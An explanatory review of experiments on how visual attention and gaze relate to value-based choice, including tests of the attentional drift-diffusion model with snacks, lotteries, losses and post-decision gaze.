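The estimates come from 39 students at the California Institute of Technology, who rated 70 snacks and then made 100 choices between pairs while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers fitted the model to half of the choices and used it to predict the rest. A θ of 0.3 fitted significantly better than 0 or 1. When they fitted the model to each student's data separately, the average θ was 0.52, and 35 of the 39 had a value below 1.

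### Why gaze and choice go together

The students tended to choose the snack they had looked at longer, even after the researchers allowed for the ratings. In the model, looking at a snack longer makes a student more likely to choose it, but preference may also guide looking. A student who fancies crisps more today than when she rated them may look at them longer and be more likely to choose them, even if looking has no effect on her choice. Or she may have already decided and be looking at her chosen snack while she presses the key. Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, compare this with choosing by hand. People's hands move towards an item just before they take it, but nobody would conclude that reaching for it made them want it.

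Krajbich and colleagues found some evidence against these alternatives. The students' first look was as likely to land on the worse snack as on the better one, and how much they liked a snack had no clear effect on how long they looked at it in the middle of a decision. The researchers also simulated a model in which people look longer at whichever snack is ahead, but looking doesn't affect the evidence. The model reproduced the link between looking time and choice only when it predicted too many separate looks. This counts against one simple version of the idea, but the researchers say they can't establish from their data that looking affects choice.

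Later research gives preference a larger role in guiding gaze. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, calculate that a person who wants to choose well should look at options that seem good but whose value is still uncertain. She would then look longer at things she likes, and what she saw would also influence her choice. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, a brain imaging study, reports that gaze amplified value signals in a region involved in decisions, but it measured where people looked without controlling it, so it doesn't settle the direction of cause either.

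### Showing one option for longer

In 2008, Armel, Beaumel and Rangel controlled how long participants viewed each option. They alternated two pictures on a screen, showing each six times, one for 300 milliseconds at a time and the other for 900. Participants then chose between them. The researchers randomized which picture appeared for longer and analyzed only pairs with similar ratings.

In the first experiment, 60 people chose between popular snacks. In the second, 105 chose between foods many people find unpleasant, such as Spam and baby food. In the third, 98 chose between art posters. The choices were real. People in the second experiment knew the researchers would strongly encourage them to eat three spoonfuls of a food they had chosen, and all of them did.

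| Options | Change in the chance of choosing the left item when it appeared for longer | Equivalent share choosing the longer-shown item | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular snacks | +7.3 points | 53.7% | 0.07 |
| Unpopular foods that the person didn't dislike | +11.2 points | 55.6% | 0.047 |
| Unpopular foods that the person disliked | −7.0 points | 46.5% | 0.04 |
| Art posters | +9.7 points | 54.9% | 0.003 |

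The model predicts the reversal for disliked foods. Suppose both foods are worth −4 and θ is 0.3. While the person looks at the left one, V changes in proportion to −4 + 1.2, or −2.8, so the evidence shifts against that food. The reversal is hard to explain if participants guessed that they were supposed to pick the item shown longer. It also counts against a theory in which looking gives any option a fixed bonus.

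However, the reversal only just reached statistical significance. The model also predicts that exposure matters least for foods people feel neutral about, but in both food experiments the effect was particularly strong for those foods. Researchers tested the model's predictions about losses again in 2026.

A person with a fixed preference could also show this reversal if she were still working out how much she liked each item. The less time she had spent looking at an item, the closer to average she might sensibly assume it was. Suppose two snacks are both worth 6 and the average is 0. She might estimate 5 for the snack she saw longer and 3 for the other, and choose the first. If both snacks were worth −6, her estimates would be −5 and −3, and she would choose the one she saw less of. Armel and colleagues thought people had enough time to judge the items, because even the shorter-shown item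 was on screen for 1.8 seconds in total. In their eye-tracking experiment, students usually took less than two seconds to compare both snacks. Participants had also rated every item beforehand, which makes learning a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### The same dots as rewards and as quantities

Attention can also make objects appear higher in contrast and more colourful, so people might choose a snack because it looks more vivid. Pleskac and colleagues tried to separate this effect from any effect of attention on value by giving two groups the same display with different instructions.

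Everyone saw two patches of flickering dots and imagined the patches as ponds, with each dot a fish at the surface. The preference group chose a pond to fish from and earned points for the number of fish that surfaced at the next instant. The perception group said which pond had more fish on average and earned points according to the average of the pond they picked.

In the first study, 61 people made 720 choices each. Just before the ponds appeared, a red dot flashed for 67 milliseconds on the left, on the right or in the centre. Participants knew that the dot gave no information about the ponds, but when it flashed on one side, they still tended to look first at the pond there. In the second study, with 63 students, the ponds alternated in the centre of the screen, so nobody had to move their eyes between them. The first pond was visible for between 33% and 75% of the viewing time.

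The researchers measured each effect by the number of extra dots a pond needed to make up for the cue or the shorter exposure. The ponds averaged between 105 and 155 dots.

| Change in presentation | Effect in the preference group | Effect in the perception group | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue on one side instead of the other | 11.0 dots | 8.0 dots | 3.0 (1.3 to 4.7) |
| First pond visible 75% of the time instead of 33% | 39.3 dots | 32.9 dots | 6.4 (2.2 to 10.7) |

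Pleskac and colleagues conclude that attention raises an option's value beyond its effect on perception. The evidence supports a modest version of this claim. The perception group showed 73% of the preference group's cue effect and 84% of its exposure effect, so most of attention's influence in these tasks doesn't seem specific to preferences. The estimates of θ follow the same pattern, since preference and perception differ more in the cue study (0.62 and 0.81) than in the exposure study (0.71 and 0.76).

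The remaining difference could also come from how the groups were paid. The preference group earned points for a single random draw, which made their feedback noisier, and in the cue study they were less sensitive to differences between the ponds. When the researchers matched 20 people from each group on sensitivity, the gap in the cue effect shrank from 3.0 dots to about 2.1, but was still probably above zero. In the exposure study, the groups did not detectably differ in sensitivity. The researchers accept that the different payments might still explain part of the result.

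People may also have confused the total number of fish they saw with the number at the surface at any moment. That would favour whichever pond was visible for longer, in both groups, without any change in how much each fish was worth.

### A habit of looking to one side

Gwinn, Leber and Krajbich (2019), in *The spillover effects of attentional learning on value-based choice*, influenced attention without changing the choice itself. In their first experiment, 42 students searched for a letter T among rotated Ls. The T was on the same side of the screen 75% of the time, and students learned to find it about half a second faster there. They then made 130 choices between pairs of similarly rated snacks, with no time limit.

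Students slightly favoured the snack on the side where the T had usually appeared. When the snacks had equal ratings, the estimated chance of choosing the one on that side was about 52%. In a later experiment with eye tracking, people also tended to look at that side first, which influenced their choices.

Both snacks stayed on the screen until the student chose, so a lack of viewing time can't explain the result. Students probably didn't connect the search task with the snacks. But they earned points every time they found the T, so most of their points came from one side of the screen. They may have learned to associate that side with reward, which could make a snack there more attractive even if they didn't look at it for longer.

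### Hiding the option out of view

When two snacks are both on the screen, a person can see something of one while looking at the other. To test whether this matters, Eum, Dolbier and Rangel (2023), in *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases*, had 50 adults each make 360 or 400 choices between snacks. In half of the choices, both snacks stayed visible, and in the other half, each snack appeared only while the person looked at its box.

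| Measure | Both visible | Other snack hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the higher-rated snack | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| Chance of choosing a snack after looking at it last, relative to looking at the other last (equal ratings) | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Increase in the chance of choosing a snack per extra second of looking at it | 24 points | 24 points |
| Estimated θ | 0.52 | 0.29 |

People took about half a second longer to choose when the snack they weren't looking at was hidden, but their choices were about as good. The link between the last look and the choice doubled. Assuming the bias is the same on both sides, people chose the last snack they looked at about 71% of the time when both were visible and 83% when one was hidden.

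Hiding the other snack also made each look longer, so Eum and colleagues used simulations to find out which change strengthened the last-look effect. Replacing only θ in the visible-snack model with its hidden-snack value reproduced most of the increase, while replacing only the pattern of looking had almost no effect. They conclude that people discount a snack more heavily when they can't see it. Since θ stayed above zero on average, people still gave some weight to the hidden snack, presumably from memory.

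The experimenters controlled whether the other snack was visible but not where people looked, so the experiment can't establish that the last look caused the choice. Someone who has already decided may want to see her snack again before she presses the key. When both snacks are visible, she can do this out of the corner of her eye, but when they are hidden, she has to look at the box. This would strengthen the link between the last look and the choice even if the discount stayed the same. It would also fit the finding that an extra second of looking had the same effect in both conditions.

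When both snacks were visible, people whose first look at a snack lasted longer than usual were more likely to choose that snack. This link disappeared when the other snack was hidden, and the model couldn't explain the change. One reason may be that it assumes people know the value of both snacks from the start, which can't be true while one is still hidden.

If hiding information strengthens the influence of gaze, experiments that hide it, such as those with covered prizes and travel prices, may lead researchers to overestimate how much attention affects choices when everything is in view.

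### The size of the effect across studies

Bhatnagar and Orquin (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice*, combined experiments that manipulated attention in choices between two options. The table shows how often people chose the option the experimenters had drawn attention to. If attention had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

| What the experimenters controlled | Chose the favoured option | 95% interval |
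|---|---|---|
| Total viewing time | 54.1% | 52.3% to 56.0% |
| Location of the last look | 53.2% | 51.8% to 54.7% |
| Location of the first look | 50.7% | 49.7% to 51.6% |

There were signs of slight publication bias, and correcting for it made the effects a little smaller. In 2020, Bhatnagar and Orquin presented an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 18 published and unpublished articles and gave an overall figure of 53.3%.

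Viewing time therefore seems to have a real but small effect on choice. A share of 54.1% would result if viewing time decided about 8% of choices and made no difference to the rest. It may matter even less in everyday life, because many of these experiments use options that people like about equally. Someone who much prefers chocolate to crisps is unlikely to choose the crisps because she looked at them for an extra half-second.

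The effect of controlling the last look is much smaller than the natural link between the last look and the choice. In Eum and colleagues' visible condition, people chose the option they looked at last 71% of the time. The drift-diffusion model can explain some of this gap. In the model, people stop looking when the evidence reaches a bound, usually while they are looking at the option they choose. The last look therefore predicts the choice partly because the choice determined which look was last.

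The weak result for first looks is harder to reconcile with the model, which predicts some advantage for the option people see first. Bhatnagar and Orquin conclude that current models need more work to explain the whole pattern.

### Asking for a decision after a look

In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (2015), Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues let participants look wherever they liked and controlled only when they had to answer. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". The computer had secretly picked one of them at random as the target. It prompted participants to choose once they had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, or after three seconds if they hadn't.

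When the gaze rule triggered the prompt, 20 participants chose the target 58.2% of the time. The figure was 55.4% in a second test, in which 21 people could also answer before the prompt. Nobody noticed that their eye movements had set the timing. The researchers concluded that they could influence moral decisions by choosing when to interrupt.

Newell and Le Pelley challenged this conclusion in 2018. *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* (Falandays and Spivey, 2020) explains that the problem is leaving out the time-outs, the questions on which three seconds passed before the person had looked at the answers for long enough. Suppose looking has no effect, and a participant answers 100 questions, always giving the answer she favoured from the start and spending most of her time looking at it.

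| Target | Questions | Gaze rule triggers the prompt | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer she already favours | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| The other answer | 50 | 30 | 20 |

She chooses the target on 45 of the 75 questions where the gaze rule triggered the prompt (60%), but on only 5 of the 25 that timed out (20%). Over all 100 questions, she chooses it half the time. Picking the target at random makes the comparison fair only if the researchers keep every question, because the time-outs are mostly questions on which she favoured the other answer.

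In Newell and Le Pelley's experiment, people usually chose the other answer on trials that timed out, and the effect on moral judgements vanished once the researchers included those trials. They did find an effect for certain perceptual judgements. Pärnamets and colleagues had reported that their effect was smaller but still significant when they included time-outs.

Falandays and Spivey suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants had firmer opinions about the statements, which came from the original Swedish study. They reworded the moral statements until people in a pilot survey split roughly evenly on them, then tested 56 students in California. They also asked other questions, such as whether bacteria can live in boiling water, but did not reword these to split opinion.

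| Questions | Time-outs | Chose the target, time-outs excluded | Chose the target on time-outs | Chose the target, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 24% | 62.7% | 20.2% | 52.3% |
| Other | 65% | 65.7% | 40.2% | 49% |

The results for moral questions are close to those of the imaginary participant whose gaze has no effect, except that the overall figure is slightly above 50%. The excess over 50% was significant in a simple test but not in one that allowed for variation between people and between questions (p = 0.087). Most of the apparent 12.7-point effect therefore came from leaving out the time-outs, and any effect of the prompt's timing was probably only a few percentage points.

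Even if an effect remained with every question included, it would not establish that looking at an answer makes people favour it. An undecided person may lean first towards one answer and then towards the other, and look at whichever she currently favours. If the computer prompts her to answer while she is looking at the target, it does so when she is already leaning that way. The timing of the prompt changes her final answer, but her gaze only reflects which way she was leaning. Researchers often control the last look by prompting people in this way, so the same problem may affect the 53.2% in the meta-analysis.

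To separate these explanations, an experimenter could record how long one person looked at each answer and when the prompt came, then show a second person the answers one at a time on the same schedule. The second person's leanings could not have affected the timing. If she also chose the target on more than half of all the questions, seeing it for longer or last must have influenced her.

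## Gaze-weighted value tested with losses and last looks

The attentional drift-diffusion model holds that people discount whatever they aren't looking at. This claim is more specific than saying that people tend to choose what they look at, so it is easier to refute. If the model is right, looking at an option should make people less likely to choose it when every option is bad, and gaze should matter most when every option is good. Two studies tested these and related predictions in 2026. Each team included one of the model's original authors, Antonio Rangel for the study of losses and Ian Krajbich for a study of snack choices.

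### Choosing between losses

The model predicts that people choosing between losses will tend to reject the option they look at longer, as with the disliked foods in the 2008 exposure experiment. If two options are each worth −4 and the discount θ is 0.5, looking at the left one halves the weight of the right one's value, so the evidence for the left option changes in proportion to −4 + 2, or −2.

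*Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices* (Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel, 2026) tested this prediction with pairs of lotteries. People made hundreds of choices with no time limit while a camera tracked their eyes. In half of the choices participants could only win money, and in the other half they could only lose it. They had to choose one lottery from each pair, and any loss came out of the $40 they received for taking part.

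In the first study, 72 people saw each lottery as a circle of 100 dots. Between 45 and 55 of the dots were coloured, and their number gave the percentage chance of winning or losing $10. The rest were white and stood for no payment. People choosing between losses could look for the circle with more white dots. They would then be comparing amounts of something good, and even the original model would predict that looking at a circle makes them more likely to choose it. In the second study, 50 people therefore saw numbers instead of dots, such as a 25% chance of losing $8.50 or a 13% chance of losing $11.30.

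Eum and colleagues expected a reversal and didn't find one. This result would be less convincing if they had tried many analyses and reported the ones that showed nothing, so they split each study into two equal samples and settled their analyses on the first before examining the second. They didn't register this plan publicly, but they report results from both samples, which agree. The table combines the two samples.

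| Measure | Dots, gains | Dots, losses | Numbers, gains | Numbers, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of choosing a lottery for each extra second spent on it rather than the other | 31 points | 31 points | 7 points | 5 points |
| Chance of choosing the lottery looked at last, when both are equally good | 80% | 80% | 66% | 67% |

No difference between gains and losses was statistically significant in either sample. The effects may not be exactly equal, but a full reversal would have been easy to detect. With dots, a reversal would have meant a gap of 62 points between gains and losses in the first row, and the data put the gap within about 6 points of zero. With numbers, it would have meant a gap of 14 points, and the estimate was 2, give or take about 2.

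### Measuring value from the worst outcome

Eum and colleagues keep the discount but apply it to a different quantity. In their revised model, people measure each option from the worst one available and divide by the range of values on offer:

f(V) = (V − worst) / (best − worst).

Suppose the worst outcome is −10 and both options are worth −4, so each is 6 better than the worst. While the person looks at the left option, the evidence moves in proportion to 6 − 0.5 × 6, or +3, so gaze favours the option she is looking at, as it does with gains. Dividing by the range changes the size of this effect but not its direction. If the best outcome is 0, the range is 10, so each option becomes 0.6 and the effect becomes 0.3.

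Another model could explain the result. If looking at an option adds a fixed bonus to the evidence for it, whatever its value, gaze will favour that option among both gains and losses. The two explanations predict different response times. In the fixed-bonus model, only the difference in value between the options affects how long people take. If people discount values measured from −10, each look pushes the evidence by 3 when both options are worth −4, but only by 1 when both are worth −8. Larger pushes carry the evidence to a bound sooner, so people should decide faster between mild losses than between severe ones. The original model predicts the opposite, because its pushes are 2 for the mild losses and 4 for the severe ones.

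People decided faster between mild losses than between severe ones, in both studies and both samples. When both lotteries were the best in the range, people took an estimated 8% less time with dots, and 24% less with numbers, than when both were the worst. This counts against both the original model and a fixed bonus on its own. However, people may take more care when they stand to lose more, which would slow their choices between severe losses even if gaze had no effect.

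When the researchers fitted the models to each person's data, the best model depended on the display. With numbers, the rescaled discount alone fitted most people best. With dots, the best model for most people was a fixed bonus, either alone or combined with the rescaled discount. The fixed-bonus model depends only on the difference between the options, which stays the same wherever people measure value from, so the people it fits best provide no evidence that anyone measures value from the worst outcome.

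### Prediction or accommodation

The absence of a reversal can't count as support for the revised model, because the researchers designed the revision to explain it. They had earlier explained it differently, by letting θ rise above 1 for losses, in a conference poster about 25 people choosing between dot lotteries, *Attentional Over-Weighting in Gains, Attentional Under-Weighting in Losses* (Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel, 2023). With θ at 1.5, looking at the left of two options worth −4 gives −4 + 6, or +2, which also restores the usual bias. But this means that people give more weight to a loss when they aren't looking at it, and the only reason to think so was the result it was meant to explain.

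The revised model is better than that, because it uses the same rule for gains and losses and its prediction about response times could have failed. But it still mainly explains results after the fact. The researchers set the reference point at the lowest average payment in each condition instead of estimating it, and they acknowledge that they haven't established exactly how people rescale values.

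They do offer one new, untested prediction. People may measure from the worst outcome only when they can't avoid a loss. If so, a person's bias should reverse when she can turn both options down. Eum and colleagues use this distinction to explain why their results differ from the 2008 results. The explanation is a little awkward, because people in the 2008 experiment also had to pick one of two foods. Eum and colleagues also mention that seeing the foods one at a time encourages people to judge each separately instead of comparing them, and this difference may matter more.

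An experimenter could also test the revised model by changing only the worst outcome. The same two options, each worth −4, could appear in one block where outcomes range from −10 to 0 and in another where outcomes range from −5 to 0. Their rescaled values would be 0.6 in the first block and 0.2 in the second, so each look should push the evidence three times as far in the first. If gaze had the same effect in both blocks, that would be evidence against the rescaled discount.

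### Last looks at better and worse snacks

The original and revised models both imply that gaze matters more when the options are better. With θ at 0.5, each look pushes the evidence by 1 if two snacks are both worth 2, and by 4 if they are both worth 8. A look at a valuable snack is therefore more likely to carry the evidence over the bound and end the decision, so the snack a person looked at last should predict her choice more reliably when she likes both.

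In *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) checked this in the experiment used to introduce the model and in three others with the same kind of snack choices. In each experiment, the link between the last look and the choice either weakened or did not change significantly as the combined value of the snacks increased.

Ting and Gluth (2025) had already tested the same prediction in *High overall values mitigate gaze-related effects in perceptual and preferential choices*. In an experiment described in Gluth and Ting's 2023 conference abstract, *Domain-specific overall value effects on choice behaviors and eye-movements*, 60 people chose between snacks and also made perceptual judgements. They were more likely to choose the snack they had looked at last when the snacks were less valuable, which is the opposite of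 what the model predicts. Their perceptual judgements did not show this pattern.

Pirrone and Gobet reanalysed earlier data and found that the discount doesn't vary with the size of the values, which they took as support for the model. But if people apply the same discount to all values, a look should have a larger effect when values are high, so the last-look results remain a problem. They are also a problem for the rescaled discount, because a better pair of snacks is still further from the worst one. A fixed bonus avoids the problem, since it doesn't depend on value.

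### Choices that contradict earlier ratings

The model also predicts that people who choose the snack they rated lower will usually have looked at it longer. With the original estimates (θ = 0.3), the student who rates crisps 4 and chocolate 5 chooses the crisps 65% of the time if she spends 70% of her time looking at them, but only 13% of the time if she spends 70% of it looking at the chocolate. The table shows the expected results for 100 choices with each looking pattern.

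| Looked mostly at | Chose the crisps, against her ratings | Chose the chocolate, in line with her ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Crisps | 65 | 35 |
| Chocolate | 13 | 87 |

When she chooses against her ratings, she has looked mostly at the chosen snack in 65 of 78 cases (83%), compared with 87 of 122 (71%) when she chooses in line with them. She can easily choose chocolate without looking at it much, but she usually has to look at crisps more to choose them. The chosen snack's lead in looking time should therefore be larger when a choice contradicts the ratings.

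Zylberberg and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in any of six food-choice experiments. This is a problem for more than the original model, because a difference is also predicted by models that add a fixed bonus for the option in view and by Callaway and colleagues' model, in which people look wherever they expect to learn the most.

Noisy ratings are one possible explanation. A student who rated crisps too low may choose them because she prefers them, even if her gaze doesn't favour them. With enough errors like this, choices that contradict the ratings would look much like the others. The researchers tried a version of the model in which values shift randomly from one choice to the next, but it fit the data no better than the other form of random variation they tried. They accept that errors in the ratings themselves still need a proper test.

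### Gaze that follows the decision

Zylberberg and colleagues propose that much of the link between gaze and choice arises after people have decided. In their model, gaze doesn't affect how evidence builds up. When the evidence reaches a bound, the person has made her choice but hasn't yet pressed a key. Before she does, her eyes move to the chosen option, if they aren't already there, and stay on it.

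Suppose a student settles on crisps at 1.2 seconds and presses the key at 1.8. Her eyes take 0.35 seconds on average to reach the chosen snack, so they usually arrive by about 1.55 seconds. Crisps are then the last thing she looks at and gain extra looking time, although neither affected her decision. On some trials she presses the key before her eyes leave the chocolate.

The researchers fitted this model to the choices and response times of the 39 students in the original experiment. They didn't use the gaze data, but the model still predicted several patterns in where the students looked. Students usually chose the snack they had looked at last, and they became steadily more likely to look at their chosen snack in the moments before the key press. The model also correctly predicted that the last look would matter no more when both snacks were good, and that the advantage in looking time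 would be the same when a choice contradicted the ratings, because where people look after a decision doesn't depend on how good the options were or how they had rated them.

The model also implies that people should be even more likely to look at the chosen snack just after they press the key, because slower eye movements have also finished by then. Most students did look at it more in the 200 milliseconds after the key press than in the 200 milliseconds before. But the rejected snack usually disappears in these experiments when people respond, so they may have been looking away from a snack they knew was about to disappear.

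The model may also explain why people who are asked to pick the snack they *don't* want look longer at the one they pick. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* (Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues, 2020) explains this by proposing that attention strengthens whatever evidence is relevant to the task, which here is evidence that a snack is bad. Zylberberg and colleagues don't rule this out, but suggest that people may simply look at whichever snack they have picked.

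### Where the new model falls short

The model can explain why people decide faster between two good snacks than between two mediocre ones only if it also assumes that judgements become noisier as value rises. Noisier evidence reaches a bound sooner. Zylberberg and colleagues point out that brain cells fire more for better options and that stronger firing varies more. But more noise should also cause more mistakes, and they acknowledge research in which people chose both faster and more accurately when the options were better.

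A fitted model in which noise changes with overall value is weak evidence that the noise really does change. *Attention as a source of overall value effects in diffusion models* simulated choices in which gaze affected the evidence, then fitted a model that left gaze out. In the fitted model, noise or the bounds changed with overall value, though neither did in the simulation.

Post-decision gaze also can't explain the whole link between looking time and choice. Students' choices followed their looking times more closely than the model predicts. On trials with two or three looks, students were more likely to choose the first snack they saw if their first look at it was longer. In the model, the length of that look doesn't affect the choice on such trials, because the decision usually comes later. So gaze and choice must be connected before the decision, although this could be because students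 looked longer at the snack they were starting to prefer.

Zylberberg and colleagues therefore tried combining the two models. In the combined model, people discount the snack they aren't looking at until they decide, and then look at the one they have chosen. This improved the predictions about last looks. But the combined model still wrongly predicted a larger advantage in looking time for choices that contradict the ratings, and it predicted too weak a link between the first look and the choice.

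### The reviewers' objections

The editors of the journal *eLife*, which publishes reviews alongside its papers, called these findings important and the methods convincing, but the reviewers raised several problems.

One reviewer questioned the timing. An average of 0.35 seconds is far too long for an eye movement alone, and the estimated delays before the key press were about twice as long as a hand normally needs. The reviewer suggested that people are still deciding during part of this time, in which case their gaze could still affect what they choose. This is a serious objection, because the model depends on a clear line between deciding and having decided.

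Zylberberg and colleagues replied that the delays are estimates from a simplified model and may also include hesitation or low motivation, among other things. They accepted that the eye delay is especially long compared with the roughly 0.1 seconds taken by monkeys trained to report decisions with their eyes. When they varied this delay over a wide range, the size of the predicted effects changed but the pattern did not. This answers the concern that the results depend on one convenient value for the delay, but leaves open the question of where the decision ends.

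Another reviewer asked for both tests on every dataset. The researchers extended the last-look test from one experiment to four, but the public data from the others lacked the necessary record of last looks. The same reviewer asked whether the predictions held for all settings of the models. In response, the researchers varied only the eye delay in the post-decision model, so it remains unclear whether the attentional model could pass with a weaker discount.

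This reviewer, from Gluth's research group, also proposed a rival, a new model by Gluth and colleagues in which people search for information efficiently. The reviewer reported that it correctly predicts the same advantage in looking time whether or not a choice contradicts the ratings. It still wrongly predicts that last looks matter slightly more for better snacks. Zylberberg and colleagues tried to fit a version of the model and found that it got the looking-time prediction wrong too, but they thought a more realistic treatment of how long each look lasts might change this. They left the model out of the paper, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

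A third reviewer asked why anyone would keep looking at something after choosing it. The researchers answered that people normally need to see an object to pick it up, and may keep looking at it out of habit even when they only have to press a key. People may also be anticipating the snack or checking their decision. To find out whether people are reacting to the rejected snack's disappearance, the researchers suggest making the chosen snack disappear instead.

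### Reconciling gaze with controlled exposure

When experimenters set how long people see each option, the viewing times affect what people choose, so gaze doesn't only follow decisions. In these experiments, people chose the option favoured by the viewing times about 54% of the time. In *Facilitating animacy perception by manipulating stimuli exposure time*, people preferred the face they had seen for longer 57% of the time, but were no more likely to judge it rounder.

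These effects are much smaller than the original discount implies. Suppose two snacks are both rated 3 and one is in view 75% of the time, as in the 2008 experiment. With θ at 0.3, the original model predicts, by a rough calculation, that people will choose that snack about 74% of the time. Lowering this to 54% would require a θ of about 0.89, which means people would discount the snack they can't see by 11% instead of 70%.

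Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that gaze after the decision could explain this gap. When people can look wherever they like, anyone who fits a model without post-decision gaze will attribute the whole link between gaze and choice to looking, and will overestimate the discount. Controlled exposure may lead to an underestimate, because people who decide before the display ends are unaffected by the rest of it. The true discount could therefore be somewhat stronger than 11%.

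A weak discount would be much harder to refute. With θ at 0.9, the student choosing between crisps and chocolate would have looked mostly at her chosen snack in 56% of the choices that contradict her ratings and 53% of the others, instead of 83% and 71%. The experiments could easily have missed a three-point difference. The discounts in the combined model that Zylberberg and colleagues rejected were probably too strong, because they were fitted before post-decision gaze was added. Refitting both parts together would be a fairer test, but a weak discount would explain even less of the link between first looks and choices. Preference would then have to guide gaze before the decision as well as after it.

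Post-decision gaze would also weaken the conclusions from the loss experiments. If people look at a lottery once they have chosen it, they will tend to look at it longest and last, whether they are choosing between gains or losses. Eum and colleagues reply that they found the link with looking time over the whole trial, not just the final moments. But the whole trial includes those moments, and the post-decision model also predicts a positive link. A weak discount on ordinary negative values could therefore have pushed people slightly away from what they looked at, while later looks at the chosen lottery hid this effect. The response times are evidence against this, since people decided more slowly when the losses were worse.

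The study with numbers included one manipulation that could help, but its results are mixed. Before each choice, people had to look for one second at a cross on the left, in the centre or on the right, which influenced where they looked first. In choices between losses, this made them slightly less likely to choose the lottery on the side of the cross (p = 0.04), as the original model would predict. The cross had no significant effect on choices between gains. Yet when the lotteries were equally good, people choosing between losses favoured the one they saw first if the cross had been on its side.

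A clearer test would show two losing lotteries one at a time, with the experimenter setting how long each is visible. Viewing time and choice could not then be linked just because people look longer at the lottery they have already chosen. People should avoid the lottery they see for longer if they discount the negative value of the one they aren't looking at, but favour it if they measure value from the worst outcome. Letting some people decline both lotteries would test whether being able to avoid a loss reverses the bias.
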